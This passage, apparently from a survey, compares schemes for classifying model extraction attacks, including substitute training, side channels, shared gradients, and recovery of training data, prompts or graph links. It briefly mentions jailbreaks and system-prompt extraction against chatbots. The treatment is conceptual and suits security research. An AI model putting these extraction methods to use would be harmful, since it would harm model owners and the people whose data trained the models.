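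Each attack has one entry in every column, except attacks that combine channels, which need two. Coqueret and colleagues, for example, use labels together with electromagnetic measurements. Knockoff Nets has single entries only because its row describes a specific experiment, and the same method also runs on related data.

All the attacks in the table that recover parameters or an architecture work with any inputs, while those that train a substitute depend on the data. This isn't a general rule, since the simulated attack on image classifiers through power traces worked better with real photographs than with noise, but it suggests why data deserves its own column. Data also affect more than the choice of queries. According to *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, the substitute's accuracy rises and falls during a data-free attack, and an attacker without any data from the target's domain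 can't tell which version to keep. The term "data-free" describes that difficulty and not the channel, which is the ordinary interface.

### What the original scheme does better

The four columns leave out technique. MAZE trains a generator against the substitute and the attack on BERT sends random words, yet their entries differ only in modality. Zhao and colleagues divide query-based attacks into substitute training, equation solving, recovery of ReLU networks, metamodels and explanation-guided attacks. Each group has its own mathematics, so a newcomer who reads one paper in a group can follow the next more easily.

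Classifying attacks by technique also helps a model's owner, because the countermeasures differ. Rounding probabilities to two decimals makes equation solving less precise but barely affects Knockoff Nets. Withholding explanations stops explanation-guided attacks, but neither measure hides a chip's power use. Zhao and colleagues also sort research by whether the model runs in the cloud, on edge devices or in federated learning, so an owner who sells cameras with a model inside can start with side channels, and one who trains a model jointly with other companies can start with shared gradients.

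A single list is also easier to use, because the few values in the table above already allow 144 combinations (three channels, four kinds of data, four modalities and three objectives), and most of them probably have no published attack.

The order of the classes is partly right. The interface belongs first because most research concerns that route. In the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, the vast majority of attack papers were about training a substitute model. Side channels belong later because they usually require a shared machine or physical access. Shared gradients are out of place. Zhao and colleagues say their order runs from explicit to implicit channels, but a server sends gradients to a participant as openly as an interface returns answers.

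The groups within the fifth class overlap, as the five classes themselves do. Its groups for vision models include data-free attacks, attacks on particular tasks and efficient attacks, and one attack can be all three. Two of the works on graph models appear under both "link stealing" and "inductive learning", because the first heading names what the attacker recovers and the second names the kind of model.

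### Whether data, prompts and links count

Zhao and colleagues count reconstructing training data among the goals of model extraction, and they also include attacks that recover prompts or the links of a graph. Their section on text models covers a jailbreak, an attack that gets a language model to break its safety rules. It's hard to see why the jailbreak belongs there, since it recovers nothing about the model.

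It makes sense to treat the other attacks together with extraction because the attacker often uses the same interface, so the owner has to watch the same traffic. Some models also contain their training data. Tramèr and colleagues solved for a kernel model's parameters and got images of handwritten digits. One attack can also make another easier. Wang and Luan note that a copied model can help an attacker recover training data, and stolen links would help an attacker copy a graph model.

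Karmakar and Basu tested how well their copies revealed which records were in the training data (membership inference). For a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits, inference was right 98.02% of the time when they attacked the target and 96.32% when they attacked a copy made with 959 queries. However, the records that weren't in the training data were colour photographs of animals and vehicles. An attack could therefore score well by telling digits from photographs, which is much easier than telling digit images used in training from other digit images.

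The main reason not to count data recovery as model extraction is that an attacker can already have the model and still want the data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, the attacker knows the model's parameters and recovers other participants' images and texts. Anyone can download an open language model and try to make it repeat its training data. The two kinds of attack also harm different people, since copying a model hurts its owner, while recovering medical records hurts the patients. Researchers measure their success differently too, so a high rate of recovered links doesn't show how well a substitute would agree with the target.

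A useful test is whether someone would need the stolen item to reproduce the target's answers. By this test, the three cases come out differently:

- A finished image classifier runs without its training data, so recovering the data isn't model extraction, except for models that store training examples as parameters.
- A graph model tied to a fixed graph uses the links every time it computes an answer. Someone with all its weights but no links couldn't reproduce its output, so the links have a good claim to be part of the model. This doesn't hold for links in the training graph of a model that accepts new graphs.
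- A system prompt is part of a chatbot but not of the language model behind it, so recovering it counts only if the target is the whole chatbot. The prompt that a customer wrote to generate a picture isn't part of the target at all.

### Other classifications

Wang and Luan's scheme separates theft of a model from theft of data better than Zhao and colleagues' does, while still allowing one attack to lead to another. It sorts attacks on AI systems by their source and target, each of which is either data or a model. Copying a model goes from model to model, recovering training data and membership inference go from model to data, and jailbreaks go from data to model. But Wang and Luan describe model extraction as copying through a limited number of queries, which leaves out an attacker who reads an architecture from a processor's cache.

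Classifying extraction attacks as data-free, data-based or cloning again produces overlapping classes, because MAZE is data-free and Knockoff Nets uses data, but both clone functionality.

Oliynyk and colleagues classify attacks separately by goal, method and type of target model. Their main division by goal, between exact properties and approximate behaviour, is the clearest of these schemes for owners who want to know what they could lose in an attack. The logistic regression, last layer and Cache Telepathy attacks fall under exact properties, and the other five attacks in the table fall under approximate behaviour. The scheme also keeps model inversion and membership inference apart as attacks on training data. But most of the literature falls under approximate behaviour, so dividing by goal alone does little to sort it. For image classifiers, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues later distinguished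 24 combinations of data, answers and architecture, which is more useful for comparing results.

Methods are also difficult to separate. Oliynyk and colleagues describe papers on side channels as a rather mixed group, because one attack often exploits several types of side channel. Any scheme that divided hardware attacks more finely would have the same difficulty.

Karmakar and Basu come closest to the four columns in their review of earlier work, where they sort attacks separately by goal, approach, target model, kind of feedback and query data. Their approach category separates attacks that recover a model directly from those that learn a copy, which supplies some of the information about technique that the columns lack. But they list only labels, probability vectors and gradients as kinds of feedback. They cite the electromagnetic attack by Batina and colleagues among the direct methods,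 though none of these three describes what that attacker measures.
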